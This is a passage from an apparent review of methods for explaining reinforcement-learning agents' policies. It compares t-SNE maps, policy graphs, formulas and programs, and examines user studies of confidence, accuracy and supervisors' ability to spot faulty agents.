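The result also applies only indirectly to t-SNE maps, because the display is based on what the screens look like, whereas Zahavy and colleagues mapped the network's activations. Matching a recording to a path tests whether people recognise behaviour, but not whether they draw false conclusions about what the network has learned.

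### When confidence and understanding come apart

Most participants in Takagi and colleagues' study agreed that the new display was useful, although it had not made them more accurate. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study likewise preferred specifications written in English but were no more accurate at judging them. Such ratings can help a designer choose between two displays that people use equally accurately, but they can't replace a test of accuracy.

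Siu and colleagues also asked people how sure they were of each answer. On average, people were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Those who knew formal methods were very confident, with no significant difference between their right and wrong answers. A supervisor could therefore not have found these experts' wrong answers by asking which ones they doubted.

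Liu and colleagues measured confidence in a second study of CAPS, with about 50 students. The students rated their confidence, saw a policy graph with step counts and failure probabilities, and answered three questions about the agent. Then they could ask up to three "what if" questions before rating their confidence again.

| Task | Responses | More confident | Less confident | Right about number of steps | Right about next action |
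|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 51 | 29.4% | 19.6% | 60.8% | 96.1% |
| Mountain Car | 44 | 47.7% | 18.2% | 79.5% | 97.7% |

The abstract reports that 68.2% of users became more confident, but that figure doesn't match the results for either task in the paper's tables. In Gridworld, 31 of the 51 students started at the highest confidence level, so they could not have become more confident. Only 55% of these students gave the right number of steps, whereas all nine who started one level above the bottom did. Liu and colleagues suspect that confident students relied on their own idea of the task and ignored the graph.

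The study also can't show that the "what if" answers improved understanding, because students answered the three accuracy questions before they asked any "what if" questions, and there was no comparison group that didn't ask them. The tables show that students whose confidence later rose had already done better on the accuracy questions.

### How the four families compare

| Family | Tests of the match with the policy | Tests with people |
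|---|---|---|
| t-SNE maps | Probes and edited activations test particular claims, but a map gives no actions to compare | Takagi and colleagues: nine people, a different kind of map, no significant gain |
| Abstractions and policy graphs | Action agreement and prediction of later actions | McCalmone and colleagues: 70% found both node and action with CAPS, in one small task |
| Predicates and formulas | Checks against recorded runs | Siu and colleagues: 45% accuracy in judging what a formula permits |
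| Trees and programs | Action agreement and return for a copy; no mismatch if the program is the policy | Silva and colleagues: trees and rule lists easier to interpret than a network |

Programs that choose the actions themselves have the strongest claim to faithfulness, and maps have the weakest. Labelled policy graphs have the most direct evidence on whether people can use them, because McCalmone and colleagues asked people to predict an agent's action and compared several graphs. Finding one node in a graph of Mountain Car is much easier than checking every plan a formula allows, so the table is not evidence that graphs are easier to understand than formulas.

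A fair comparison would describe the same agent in all four ways and ask every group of people the same questions. Saulières describes a partial attempt by Pierson and colleagues (2024), who compared HIGHLIGHTS videos, videos with saliency maps, graphs of the agent's behaviour, and graphs with saliency maps. They did not test formulas or programs.

The agents in these experiments were also much simpler than those that most need explaining. Mountain Car has three actions, and the opponents in Siu and colleagues' game never move. Graphs and trees get larger in harder tasks, and the small studies don't show how quickly people's accuracy would fall as a result.

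There is even less evidence on the third question, whether explanations improve real work. The closest is Sreedharan and colleagues' study, in which Sokoban players were faster with explanations, but they were learning the rules of a puzzle. The people in the other studies had no responsibility for a working system and lost nothing when an agent failed.

A test closer to a supervisor's job would mix sound agents with faulty ones and ask people which to approve. The results should include both the share of faulty agents people reject and the share of sound agents they reject by mistake, because overall accuracy can hide a failure to catch faulty agents. If nine agents in ten are sound, a person who approves every one of them is right 90% of the time but catches no faults. Siu and colleagues' participants leaned towards approval.
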